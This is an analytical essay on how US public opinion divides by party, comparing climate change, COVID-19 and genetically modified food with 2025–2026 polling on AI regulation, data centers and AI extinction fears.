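Since 1997 Gallup has also asked whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The sociologist Dunlap compared the first results with those from 2008 in *Climate-Change Views*. Later results appear in Gallup (2021) and in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, which reports Gallup's March 2026 survey.

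| Year | Democrats saying effects have begun | Republicans saying effects have begun | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2008 | 76% | 41% | 35 |
| 2021 | 82% | 29% | 53 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

The partisan gap was 13 points in 2001 and 37 in 2016, about the same as in 2008. Most of the widening came in two periods. The first began around the time of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that committed rich countries to cutting emissions. The second coincided with the first presidency of Donald Trump, who had called global warming a hoax.

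Although the partisan gap grew by 19 points between 2008 and 2026, the share of all adults who said the effects of climate change had begun was 61% in both years.

Democrats changed more than Republicans on this question, although accounts of this history usually concentrate on Republican skepticism. The Democratic figure rose 36 points between 1997 and 2026, while the Republican figure fell 19. Republicans changed more when Gallup asked whether the news exaggerated the seriousness of global warming. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who thought so rose from 34% to 59%, and the share of Democrats fell from 23% to 18%.

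Democrats and Republicans already differed on some climate questions in 1997, when 36% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans expected warming to threaten them or their way of life during their lifetimes. The division over policy is now very stable. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans told Pew Research Center in March that they supported more federal action, and that this gap had not been below 51 points in the decade Pew had asked the question.

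A partisan gap can also widen because people change parties. Suppose there are 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and half of each group believe that warming has begun. If 20 Democrats who doubt it become Republicans and 20 Republicans who believe it become Democrats, 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans will believe it. That is a 40-point gap, even though nobody has changed their mind about the climate. Some of the real gap probably arose this way, since many Americans changed parties over those three decades and younger voters replaced older ones.

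### Party cues, organized denial and conservative media

Republicans and Democrats in Congress had voted somewhat differently on the environment since 1970, and the difference became much larger after Republicans won the House in 1994. Among the public, Democrats' support for environmental spending was typically only about 10 points higher than Republicans' until the mid-1990s. Then conservative commentators such as the radio host Rush Limbaugh attacked the evidence for warming and the Kyoto Protocol. Dunlap thinks their campaign helped turn Republican leaders into skeptics, and that ordinary Republicans followed.

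Many scholars also stress organized denial, the efforts of companies and think tanks to spread doubt about climate science. *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) argues that fossil fuel and related industries worked with the conservative movement for decades to spread an anti-regulation message, and that this hardened Republican resistance.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, put more weight on what Republicans heard from Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into an index of climate skepticism, with quarterly values from 2001 to 2014 and annual values back to 1986. They used software to analyze news coverage over the same years and measure possible causes of skepticism, including messages from each party's politicians. Changes in skepticism, even among Republicans, were associated with these party cues, especially those from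 Democrats. They argue that the Democratic messages came first and caused a backlash. An experiment on party cues with 3,000 people from Mechanical Turk gave further evidence that people react against the other party.

A 2018 analysis of more than 8,000 news stories found that politicians received more coverage than organized skeptics did. Democrats appeared more often than Republicans and consistently supported climate science, while Republican messages were ambiguous until late in the period. Republicans who followed the mainstream news in those years would therefore have heard Democrats call for action more often than they heard their own leaders deny the problem.

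George Marshall, the founder of Climate Outreach, objected in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that messages from the two sides are not equivalent. He argued that a confident performer with a good story will persuade more people than a scientist who has to mention every uncertainty. If he is right, counting messages understates the influence of climate denial.

Dunlap's Gallup figures give Merkley and Stecula some support. Between 1997 and 2008, the share of Republicans who said most scientists believe global warming is occurring rose from 39% to 56%, while the share who said its effects had begun fell. If the denial campaign had worked mainly by convincing Republicans that scientists disagreed, the first figure should have fallen too. But it might have risen more without the campaign, since the same figure for Democrats rose from 51% to 74%.

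The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. Think tanks may have supplied Republican politicians with arguments even if they reached few voters directly. A study of news coverage would then show the politicians' influence but not the think tanks'.

The evidence on conservative media's role is suggestive but weak. Common Dreams (2013) describes a survey of more than 1,000 Americans in 2008 and 2011. People who used Fox News and Rush Limbaugh's show more tended to trust scientists less, and people who trusted scientists less tended to believe less in global warming. But people who already distrusted scientists may have preferred those programs.

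Carmichael and his colleagues compared changes in each party's concern with changes in the number of climate stories in various media over 54 quarters. When Limbaugh's coverage rose by one standard deviation, Republican concern fell by about 0.25 standard deviations and Democratic concern rose by 0.39. Coverage on Fox News had no detectable relationship with Republican concern. More coverage on PBS, the public broadcaster, was associated with less concern among Republicans, which Carmichael and his colleagues interpret as a backlash much like the one Merkley and Stecula describe.

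The PBS result is uncertain. In the same model, coverage on ABC, CBS and NBC appeared to raise Republican concern by exactly as much as PBS coverage lowered it. Broadcasters tend to cover climate change at the same times, and a model based on so few quarters of data can easily show opposite effects for variables that rise and fall together. The researchers also counted stories without analyzing their content.

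Limbaugh and public radio together accounted for 10% of the variation in Republican concern, while a model containing unemployment, economic output and war deaths accounted for 52%. Concern fell as unemployment rose. The researchers had too little data to test the media and the economy together. Unemployment was very high in 2009 and 2010, when Congress was also debating a major climate bill, so some of the apparent effect of Limbaugh's broadcasts could be an effect of the recession.

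### COVID-19 in months instead of decades

Doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19 in January 2020. *Elusive Consensus* (Green, Edgerton and colleagues, 2020) studied what members of Congress tweeted about the virus over the following weeks. It measured disagreement by how accurately a computer program could predict a member's party from the text and date of a tweet. If Democrats and Republicans had written about the virus in the same way, the program would have done no better than chance.

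The program was most successful in mid-February, before most Americans had changed their daily lives. Democrats wrote about the virus more often and emphasized the threats to public health and workers, while Republicans wrote more about China and businesses. These are differences of emphasis, since a congressman can blame China for a virus without denying that it is dangerous. But voters who heard only one party would have had a different impression of the problem from voters who heard only the other.

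*Partisan Differences in Twitter Language Among US Legislators During the COVID-19 Pandemic* covers more than 300,000 tweets from January to October 2020. It reports that Democrats in Congress wrote relatively more about testing and public health guidelines, and Republicans about vaccine development and hospital equipment.

In mid-March 2020, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans told Pew that the virus was a major threat to US public health. In July the figures were 85% and 46%. The partisan gap had grown from 26 points to 39, even though Republicans had become more worried too. Very few people change parties in four months, so party switching can't explain much of this growth, though it might for climate change.

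People acted on these views. Using phone location data, Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that people in Republican-voting counties were already distancing less that spring. In September 2021, Gallup found that 92% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans said they had received at least one vaccine dose.

Death records provide evidence that doesn't depend on survey answers. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz matched deaths in Florida and Ohio to voter registrations, then estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. Before vaccines were open to all adults, registered Republicans and Democrats had similar excess death rates. From May to December 2021, the rate was 43% higher among Republicans. The difference was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates.

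The researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated, and most of the difference came from Ohio. Vaccination is still the most plausible explanation, because the gap opened only once people could choose to get a vaccine. Republicans' lower sense of risk in 2020 had not produced a clear difference in deaths. A person's danger probably depended a great deal on how many people nearby were infected before there were vaccines, and much more on whether that person chose to get vaccinated afterward.

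This is strong evidence that partisan survey answers can be more than cheerleading. It is consistent with the payment experiments, in which paying respondents did little or nothing to narrow partisan gaps on COVID-19. A pollster who dismissed Republicans' answers about the virus as a way of supporting Trump would have failed to predict many of their decisions.

Republicans' views on vaccination cannot be explained simply by voters copying their leaders, however. *Partisan Differences in Legislators' Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* covers 14,519 tweets by state and federal legislators between February and December 2020. Republican legislators were more likely than Democratic legislators to celebrate the vaccine's rapid development, which the Trump administration had funded. If Republican voters had simply adopted this enthusiasm, they would have been eager to get vaccinated.

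Some Republican politicians and commentators became more critical of the vaccine in 2021, when it was available and a Democratic administration was promoting it. That would fit Merkley and Stecula's theory, since President Biden's appeals would have been cues from the other party. But when Trump recommended the vaccine at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed him.

Canadian politicians did not divide over COVID-19 in the same way. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examined 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by members of Canada's parliament up to late March 2020. Members of all three parties in the study stressed distancing and hygiene about equally, and none suggested that concern was exaggerated. The Canadian public also broadly agreed across party lines.

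### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified food seemed at least as likely as climate change to divide Americans by party. In a 2015 Pew report, 88% of scientists surveyed said it was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. Large companies also had billions of dollars at stake, and activists wanted the government to regulate it.

The public did not divide by party over genetically modified foods. In a 2016 Pew survey, about four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats said these foods were worse for people's health than other foods. That July, a Republican-controlled Congress passed a law that required companies to disclose genetically modified ingredients and overrode stricter state rules. Members of both parties voted on each side, and President Obama, a Democrat, signed it.

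Public opinion can shift quickly in response to one side's arguments even when an issue does not become partisan. In a September 2012 poll by USC and the *Los Angeles Times*, 61% of California voters supported a ballot measure to require labels on genetically modified food. Food and seed companies then spent heavily on advertising to argue that labels would raise grocery bills. Support had fallen to 44% by late October, and voters narrowly rejected the measure in November.

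### What it takes for opinion to divide

The climate and COVID-19 cases suggest four conditions under which the public divides by party.

| Condition | Climate change | COVID-19 in the US | Genetically modified food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders visibly disagree | Yes, increasingly from the 1990s | Yes, within weeks | Mostly no |
| News coverage shows the disagreement | Yes | Yes | Mostly companies against activists |
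| The issue connects to an older dispute over government or identity | Yes, over taxes and regulation | Yes, over restrictions on people and businesses | Yes, over regulation of business |
| Enough time passes | Decades | Weeks to months | Two decades |

Time explains the least about why some issues became partisan and others did not. Americans had been eating genetically modified food since the mid-1990s and still had not divided over it along party lines by 2016, while COVID-19 became partisan within a few weeks. Time probably matters because it gives leaders more chances to take sides and voters more chances to hear about it, but heavy news coverage can do the same quickly.

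A connection to an older dispute is also not enough to make an issue partisan. Mandatory food labels are a form of business regulation, which Republicans and Democrats have argued about for generations. But farm-state politicians in both parties had reasons to side with growers, and suspicion of unnatural food appeals to people on the left and the right. Politicians could have made labels part of the usual argument about regulation, but most had little to gain from it.

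Coverage is harder to assess because there were plenty of stories about the labeling campaigns, but they mostly lacked a Democratic side and a Republican side. A reader could learn a lot about the dispute without learning what people in her party were supposed to think. Coverage therefore seems to divide the public only when it includes party cues, and it can't include many if politicians don't provide them.

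That leaves disagreement between leaders as the condition that best separates the cases. The comparison with Canada supports this, and is better in one respect because the disease was the same in both countries. If Merkley and Stecula are right, though, one party can divide the public by adopting a cause that the other party's supporters then reject, even while the other party's leaders are vague or silent. The condition would then be that voters come to associate an issue with one party.

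Genetically modified food is only one contrast case, and it also differed from climate change and COVID-19 in how much the policies demanded of people, which may matter. Food labels require little of anyone, whereas climate policy threatened jobs in coal, oil and gas, and pandemic restrictions closed businesses. Egan and Mullin note that Republican voters are concentrated in jobs and places that depend on carbon-intensive industries. Perhaps politicians divided over climate change because climate policy would hurt one party's supporters more than the other's, and never divided over food labels because labels affected both about equally.

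Opinion can also divide without politicians' influence. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that exposure to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives, but had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Religion, which people usually learn at home and in church, is the most likely reason for the difference. The four conditions apply to issues where most people start without a strong view.

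### Whether leaders moved voters

Tesler's comparison is some of the best evidence that leaders influenced opinion on climate change. Conservatives who follow the news were more likely to reject global warming but not evolution, which suggests that they weren't simply more inclined to reject science. He also found that opinion about warming changed with the amount of ideological argument people were exposed to, across periods, countries and experimental groups.

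The effect of education fits this explanation. McCright and Dunlap (2011) analyzed ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that more educated Democrats were more likely to accept the scientific consensus and worry about warming. Among Republicans, the relationship was weaker or reversed. Zaller's model would predict this if educated people follow politics more closely. But educated people are also better at finding arguments for what they already want to believe, which could produce the same pattern without any influence from politicians.

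The dates alone don't establish that politicians' speeches changed voters' opinions. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, reports that members changed what they said about climate change in response to news stories and outside events. If a hurricane or a United Nations report prompts Democrats to give speeches and also annoys Republican voters, skepticism will rise along with the speeches even if no voter hears them. A politician may also speak out because she expects her party's voters to move in that direction, so her speech may come before the change without causing it.

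Voters influence leaders too. Egan and Mullin describe the Republican Party's resistance to climate policy as a response to its voters' interests. Democrats once faced the same pressure. In 2009, more than one in six House Democrats voted against their own party's bill to limit emissions, and many of the doubters came from places that relied on fossil fuels. Party discipline became easier as Democrats lost those seats and gained others with many educated professionals.

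In 2008, Republicans nominated John McCain, a senator who had proposed laws to limit carbon emissions. Dunlap wondered at the time whether Republican voters would move toward their candidate's position, but the share of Republicans who told Gallup that the effects of warming had begun fell from 41% that year to 29% in 2010. By then McCain had lost the election and other Republicans were attacking the Democrats' climate bill, so voters had newer cues to follow. Still, his nomination and the boos for Trump in Alabama suggest that a leader has trouble bringing his party to a position that its supporters already associate with the other side.

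Politicians' disagreement probably drove a substantial part of the public's division over climate change and helped start the one over COVID-19. The cue experiments show that leaders can change opinions, and the comparisons with evolution and with Canada suggest that they did so outside experiments. None of the studies can separate the politicians' share of today's 54-point gap over climate change from the share due to economic interests, the media or people changing parties. Doing so would require interviewing the same people before and after their leaders divided, which is no longer possible for climate change because the leaders divided three decades ago.

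## Whether opinion on AI and data centers is dividing by party

If opinion on AI were dividing by party as opinion on climate change did, Democrats and Republicans would give increasingly different answers to the same poll questions. Their answers on data centers have diverged in one series of polls, but much less in another. The evidence on regulation is mixed. In 2025, the parties were equally worried about AI in general, after years in which Republicans had been more worried.

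Comparisons over time are reliable only when the same pollster repeats a question. In early December 2025, two pollsters asked registered voters about data centers in their own communities, and both found 36% in support. But Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports 32% opposed and 32% unsure, while Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports 52% opposed. Anyone who compared an earlier figure from one pollster with a later figure from the other could find a large trend where there was none.

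The table therefore pairs results from the same pollster. The Pew Research Center figures come from its reports *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. The POLITICO rows, from Washington Examiner and BTW Media, compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with people who voted for Donald Trump. Change Research's later figures are ranges because it used two slightly different wordings in April.

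| Answer | Pollster | Earlier | Later | Gap (Democrats minus Republicans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew | 2023: D 46%, R 59% | June 2025: D 51%, R 50% | −13, then +1 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | Pew | 2024: D 54%, R 70% | Feb. 2026: D 74%, R 61% | −16, then +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | Pew | 2024: D 59%, R 60% | Feb. 2026: D 65%, R 53% | −1, then +12 |
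| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | Spring 2026: D 77%, R 53% | Summer 2026: D 80%, R 58% | +24, then +22 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator | Dec. 2025: D 63%, R 59% | Oct. 2026: D 74%, R 61% | +4, then +13 |
| Oppose a data center within three miles | POLITICO | Jan. 2026: D 33%, R 26% | July 2026: D 53%, R 33% | +7, then +20 |
| Support a data center within three miles | POLITICO | Jan. 2026: D 36%, R 45% | July 2026: D 22%, R 34% | −9, then −12 |
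| Support building data centers nationally | Change Research | Dec. 2025: D 33%, R 56% | Apr. 2026: D 23–24%, R 47–52% | −23, then −23 to −29 |

### Worry about AI

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed overall, but it fell by nine points among Republicans and rose by five among Democrats.

Age explains at most part of this. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that, over the same two years, concern rose five points among adults under 30 but fell seven points among those aged 50 to 64 and five among those 65 and over. Older Americans are more often Republican, so these changes would have brought the parties closer together. But concern did not fall by nine points in any age group, so something besides age must have reassured Republicans.

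The change of president is a likely cause, since Democrats and Republicans also switched positions on whether they trusted the government to regulate AI. Their views of AI companies were almost identical in 2024 but 12 points apart by February 2026, perhaps because technology executives had drawn closer to Trump.

If the presidency matters this much, the parties may have been equally concerned in June 2025 because Democrats were overtaking Republicans. Later polls suggest this, though they worded their questions differently. In May 2026, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In October, 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans told Navigator Research they were more anxious than hopeful about AI. Pew asked its own question again in June 2026, but McClain and Park report the results by age, not by party.

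### Support for regulation

In Annenberg's surveys, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on regulation was about the same in summer as in spring, while Navigator's grew from 4 points to 13. That growth could be partly chance. If each Navigator survey included about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, chance alone could change the gap by about nine points, as much as it changed. Annenberg mostly interviewed the same people twice, but only four months apart.

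Navigator found a 4-point gap between the parties in December, and Annenberg found a 24-point gap two or three months later. The wording may explain much of the difference. Navigator asked whether there should be more regulation to limit AI's potential harm to society. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, which gives Democrats a chance to criticize a Republican administration. USC also asked about the government's record, in an October survey that Millman reported, and found an 18-point gap, with 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans saying "too little". Navigator's gap that month was 13 points.

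Questions that name politicians divide people by party far more. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same respondents whether Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. AI is less partisan than those issues, but most Democrats are already willing to judge AI regulation by who is in charge.

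None of these surveys found a majority of Republicans satisfied with the current amount of regulation. The partisan gap on AI regulation is less than half the 56-point gap that Pew found in March on federal action against climate change. A senator could propose AI rules without going against most voters in either party, at least until voters associate the bill with a particular politician.

### Data centers

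Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, describe attitudes toward data centers as increasingly sour and politically polarized. Both descriptions are right. Between January and July, opposition to a nearby data center rose by 20 points among Harris voters and by about 7 among Trump voters, so the gap between them almost tripled.

Support for a nearby data center, by contrast, fell by similar amounts in both parties' voters, 14 points among Harris voters and 11 among Trump voters. The gap between them grew by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. But more Trump voters ended up neutral. The share who neither supported nor opposed a nearby data center rose from 29% to 33% among Trump voters and fell from 31% to 25% among Harris voters.

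For example, Eriech Tapia, a Republican in northern Virginia, said that data centers help the country compete but that he worries about how much electricity they use (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

In Change Research's series, national support fell in both parties between December and April, with no clear change in the gap. In POLITICO's January poll, support dropped when a question mentioned both Trump and AI, and either could have caused the drop. Change Research's April survey found 37% support for building data centers nationally when the question did not mention AI and 35% when it did. This small difference suggests that Trump's name caused most of the drop in January. But opinion had worsened by April, and people may have come to think of AI whenever they heard about data centers.

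Polls agree more closely on the size of the partisan gap than on the level of opposition to data centers. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed local data centers, a gap of 15 points. In April, Change Research found opposition of 73–76% among Democrats and 53–55% among Republicans, a gap of about 20 points. POLITICO found a 20-point gap in July, although its figures for opposition were much lower. In October, CNBC asked about data centers within ten miles of home. Political Wire reports that 80% of Democrats were opposed and 4% in favor, while 24% of Republicans and people who lean Republican were in favor.

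Much of the partisan division comes from liberal Democrats. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* reports on a January 2026 survey of 8,512 adults.

| Group | Mostly bad for the environment | Mostly bad for home energy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 66% | 57% |
| Moderate or conservative Democrats | 38% | 35% |
| Republicans | 31% | 33% |

Moderate and conservative Democrats were much closer to Republicans than to liberal Democrats. Liberal Democrats may have been the first to form an opinion, since people who had heard a lot about data centers saw more harm in them. Views in general have since worsened, as Brian Kennedy (2026) reported in September in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*. If moderate Democrats are catching up with liberals, that alone would widen the gap between the parties.

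### Four triggers in state legislatures

Democrats and Republicans were further apart on the environment than on energy costs. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) offers an explanation for differences like this one, based on how state lawmakers handled AI between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four things that can make a new issue partisan: how lawmakers define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field the issue becomes attached to.

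The four cases are all laws that states passed. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill to regulate software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first warned of racial bias, which other legislators disputed. Supporters then argued that defendants should be able to see how the software worked, and dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. Companies that insure bail bonds had helped to draft it because the software threatened their business.

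In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, although it contained no penalties.

Colorado provides the best comparison because its legislators considered two bills a year apart. The 2021 bill addressed discrimination by insurers that use AI. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, with no academics present, and the vote followed party lines. The 2022 bill paused new purchases of facial recognition systems by police and schools. Six academics supported it, the companies that make the systems had little lobbying experience, and some Republicans voted for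 it, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

The two Colorado bills differed in so many ways that nobody can say which difference won over the Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues also left out bills that failed, and some of those may have failed because of partisanship.

They also surveyed legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They emailed 7,355 legislators and received 129 replies, about 2%. Seventy-six percent of the Democrats and 70% of the Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed more on regulation: 67% of the Democrats and 38% of the Republicans preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight. On police use of AI, 51% of the Democrats and 18% of the Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

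The survey had about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance can produce a difference of up to 18 points between them. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that the parties disagreed about policing and formal regulation, but weak evidence that they agreed on any issue, because it would have missed many real differences.

Jacobson and colleagues use the term pseudo-consensus for cases where the parties support the same rule for different reasons, and the idea is useful for reading polls. Republicans may accept a rule about notifying people because it heads off stricter rules, while Democrats accept it as a first step toward them. The same could be true of voters. The Republicans and Democrats who told Annenberg that government had done too little may want quite different things, and would discover this only when Congress proposed something specific. However, most Republicans in the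 University of Maryland's survey favored mandatory testing of AI programs, which is far from the mildest option.

The four triggers also fit Pew's results on data centers. The gap between the parties was 19 points on environmental protection, which they have long disputed, and 11 points on high electricity bills, which worry people in both parties. Ramakrishnan and Sanders report that the share of Americans very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% over the past year, and that Democrats drove much of the increase. Opponents of data centers who want Republican allies would probably do better to talk about electricity bills than about the environment.

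### Beliefs about who gains and loses

Jobs could also divide the parties. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's likely effects on prices, product quality and work. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who give similar patterns of answers. For example, if people who expect AI to replace workers also tend to expect it to harm consumers, the method may group them together, whatever their age, income or party.

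*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers found four groups with different expectations about AI's economic effects. One group expects AI to help workers and lower prices, while another expects companies to replace people and consumers to suffer. People who see AI as a threat prefer policies that stop or delay job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans, while optimists prefer to help workers adapt through education and retraining. These beliefs already align with political preferences, and the researchers think politicians could easily exploit them.

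This shows that a partisan dispute could develop, but a single survey can't show whether the parties are moving apart or whether people took their beliefs from politicians. People may have formed their beliefs at work, since Democrats and Republicans tend to have different jobs. Such differences in background can strongly affect comparisons between the parties. *The Politics of AI*, a study of Gallup's workforce surveys, found that 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the study accounted for education.

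Occupation might also explain some of the gap in worry about jobs. In Annenberg's spring survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. If Democrats more often do work that AI can do, they have more reason to worry, whatever their leaders say. In *Mapping the Mindsets*, Magistro (2026) announced a two-year project to track Americans' beliefs about AI in the workplace, which should show whether Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs are drifting apart.

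### What party leaders are saying

Trump has taken the clearest position. In December 2025, he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He has also accused communities that block data centers of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*.

Many Republican politicians have not followed Trump. Tech Brew (2025) notes that 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state AI laws in the summer before his order, and that Senate Republicans were investigating AI companies over children's safety. Viral Trends Report (2026) names Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, among the Republicans who broke with Trump over data centers. Republican-governed Texas and Democratic-governed New York both paused permits for large data centers.

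Democrats disagree about how far to go. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Representative Haley Stevens, a centrist Democrat, called for a clear framework that would protect taxpayers and union jobs. But Democratic candidates had reason to oppose data centers even in February. That month, 20% of Democrats told POLITICO they would be less likely to support a Democrat who favored a data center, while only 7% said this of a Democrat who opposed one.

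POLITICO reported that by October candidates across the country had rushed to take positions on AI and data centers, and that Democrats were benefiting as they moved to oppose construction. Voters may be starting to connect the issue with one party. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that 23% of voters trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most chose neither or said they didn't know. The following September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats. That advantage may not be specific to AI, because the firm also found Democrats ahead on national security around that time.

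### Whether AI will follow climate change

Data centers now meet most of the conditions that preceded the division over climate change. They get heavy news coverage, they are tied to an old argument about energy and the environment, and the president supports them while a growing number of Democrats oppose them. If Merkley and Stecula are right that Republicans turned against climate policy partly because Democrats championed it, Republicans might now become more favorable to data centers because Democrats campaign against them.

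Opinion on data centers has not been dividing by party so far. Republican opposition rose during the same months in which Democratic candidates began campaigning against data centers, despite Trump's support for them. On climate, by contrast, Republicans became more skeptical as Democrats became more worried.

However, the gap between the parties can grow even when both move in the same direction. Both became more worried about COVID-19 in 2020 while the gap between them widened, and POLITICO's figures on opposition to data centers show the same pattern.

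Battiston and colleagues, who found that made-up political statements brought people's views of AI closer together, suggest that technologies with very uncertain effects may not polarize the public as past economic shocks did. They also found that parties in Europe and the United States had said little about AI in their platforms and on social media. But they tested statements without party labels at a time when voters had few real political cues about AI, and the 2026 campaigns have since provided many more.

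Splits within both parties are probably the main obstacle to a partisan division like the one over climate. Republican voters who oppose a data center can still agree with DeSantis, and Democrats who want the construction jobs can point to Stevens. Goddard's report on POLITICO's September poll and a June poll by The Center Square suggest that Republican voters are divided. In the June poll, 41% of Trump voters said competing with China mattered most, while 44% said data centers were not worth the costs and strain. Harris voters chose the second answer by 63% to 19%.

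Such splits can close, as the one among Republicans over climate policy did after John McCain's defeat in 2008. Republican leaders would find it harder to unite their voters behind data centers, because those voters would have to accept the noise and higher utility bills they fear. Uniting them against AI regulation might be easier, because most people will never see the rules in operation. A bill that became known as Sanders's bill, or a Republican campaign against a specific set of rules, could turn a 15- or 20-point gap between the parties into a much larger one.

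Distrust of how government and companies handle AI also differs from climate opinion in that the gap between the parties reversed when the presidency changed hands. Democrats have been more worried than Republicans about the climate since the late 1990s, under presidents of both parties. On AI, Republicans had less confidence than Democrats in government regulation under President Biden, and Democrats have less under Trump. If a Democrat wins the White House in 2028 and the gap reverses again, people will have been judging the administration more than the technology.

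## Priorities, petitions and votes as tests of stated concern

Most Americans who say they fear that AI will wipe out humanity don't treat it as an important issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine, between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five percent of respondents thought extinction was likely and didn't name AI.

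By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27), compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these figures imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether a voter gave AI priority. Most voters who did must have had something else in mind, such as jobs.

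### Why the fear has so little priority

Respondents who exaggerated the danger to promote regulation could just as easily have named AI as a top issue, so insincerity may not explain the 27%. Careless clicking and the tendency to agree with pollsters could account for several points of the 27%, but probably not most of it.

People may also use the word "likely" loosely. When POLITICO's pollster offered finer choices, far more people saw a significant or moderate risk to humanity than said AI would almost certainly destroy it. Some of The Argument's 27% may have meant only that extinction was a serious possibility. That alone doesn't explain much, because even a one-in-ten chance that everyone will die in the next few years would be a good reason to rank AI above inflation. The timing people expect matters more, since a voter who thinks AI will probably end humanity in some later century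 can sensibly worry about grocery prices first.

Others may doubt that politics can help. Most Democrats and most Republicans told Pew in February that they had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and voters who feel that way have less reason to choose a candidate based on AI policy. If this were the main explanation, then among people who feared extinction, those who trusted the government to regulate AI should have ranked the issue much higher than those who didn't. Pollsters could compare the two groups to check.

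Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, favors a fourth explanation, that the concern is real but stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but they did not oppose a ban in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022.

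This seems the most plausible of the four, although there is little evidence for it. Voters might want to protect factory workers because they have sympathized with them for decades, whatever they think of AI. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs pointed out that the abortion comparison also implies that it may take a crisis to make AI a priority.

### How pollsters measure priority

When a poll limits voters to two top issues, a voter who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Other polls set different limits, and the share of voters who appear to care about AI ranges from under 1% to more than half.

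Just before the November midterm elections, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected several results for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. After the elections, Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal described the firm's findings at an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls, which question people who have just voted.

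| What voters were asked for | Poll in 2026 | Share giving AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue for their vote, with a free choice of answer | New York Times/Siena, October | Under 0.5% |
| What drove their vote | Cygnal, after the election | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the country | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 3% |
| Two top issues | The Argument, May and June | 6% |
| Whether data centers were a major factor | CBS News exit poll, November | Over half |

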